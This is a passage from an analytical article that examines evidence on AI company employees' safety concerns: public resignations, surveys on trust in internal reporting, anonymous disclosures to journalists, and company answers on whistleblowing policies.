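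Public resignations over safety are also rare compared with ordinary turnover. At a company with 5,000 employees, a tenth of whom leave each year, five such resignations would be 1% of the year's departures and 0.1% of the staff. Many more people could have left for the same reason without saying so, or stayed to change things from inside. Nanda, for example, told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks.

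A better measure would be to ask everyone who leaves why they left. Many companies hold exit interviews, but people who want a good reference may not be frank in them. An independent organisation could instead find former staff through public career profiles and ask them a year after they leave.

### Do staff trust internal reporting?

Two publications offer some evidence on whether employees who worry about a specific danger would report it inside the company, but neither can be used to estimate what percentage would.

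*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an anonymous survey of AI employees as evidence that staff either don't know how to report concerns or fear retaliation for reporting them. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, their employers or the questions. One respondent thought that "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach" for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more formal channel. Another believed that going to the government would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

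The authors promised that OAISIS, the group now called AIWI, would publish a full analysis within months. AIWI's appeal *Call on AI Companies* makes similar points and attributes them to interviews and conversations with insiders. One quotation, in which an employee expects "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, appears word for word in both publications. The two probably rely at least partly on the same people, so they are probably not independent findings. Both were also part of campaigns for better whistleblower protection, and the organisers had a reason to pick the most worrying answers.

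Employees' actions fit these accounts. In a collection of case studies, AIWI reports that over the past year, insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists far more often than under their own names. This suggests that public resignations reveal only part of the dissent in these companies, though AIWI can count only the anonymous cases that journalists publish.

AI companies have answered more questions on this subject than their staff have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked AI companies 16 questions about whistleblowing for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In an earlier round, reported in its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said its policy was public, xAI and Anthropic said theirs existed but weren't public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. These answers can show that a company has a policy,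 but not whether its engineers know about it or would dare to use it.

AIWI has asked companies to publish how many of their employees know about, understand and trust their reporting systems. It argues that any company that takes the matter seriously should already collect these figures. This would be one of the easier surveys to run, because a company can send it to every employee. To get honest answers, the company would need to have an outside organisation collect the responses and keep individual ones from management.
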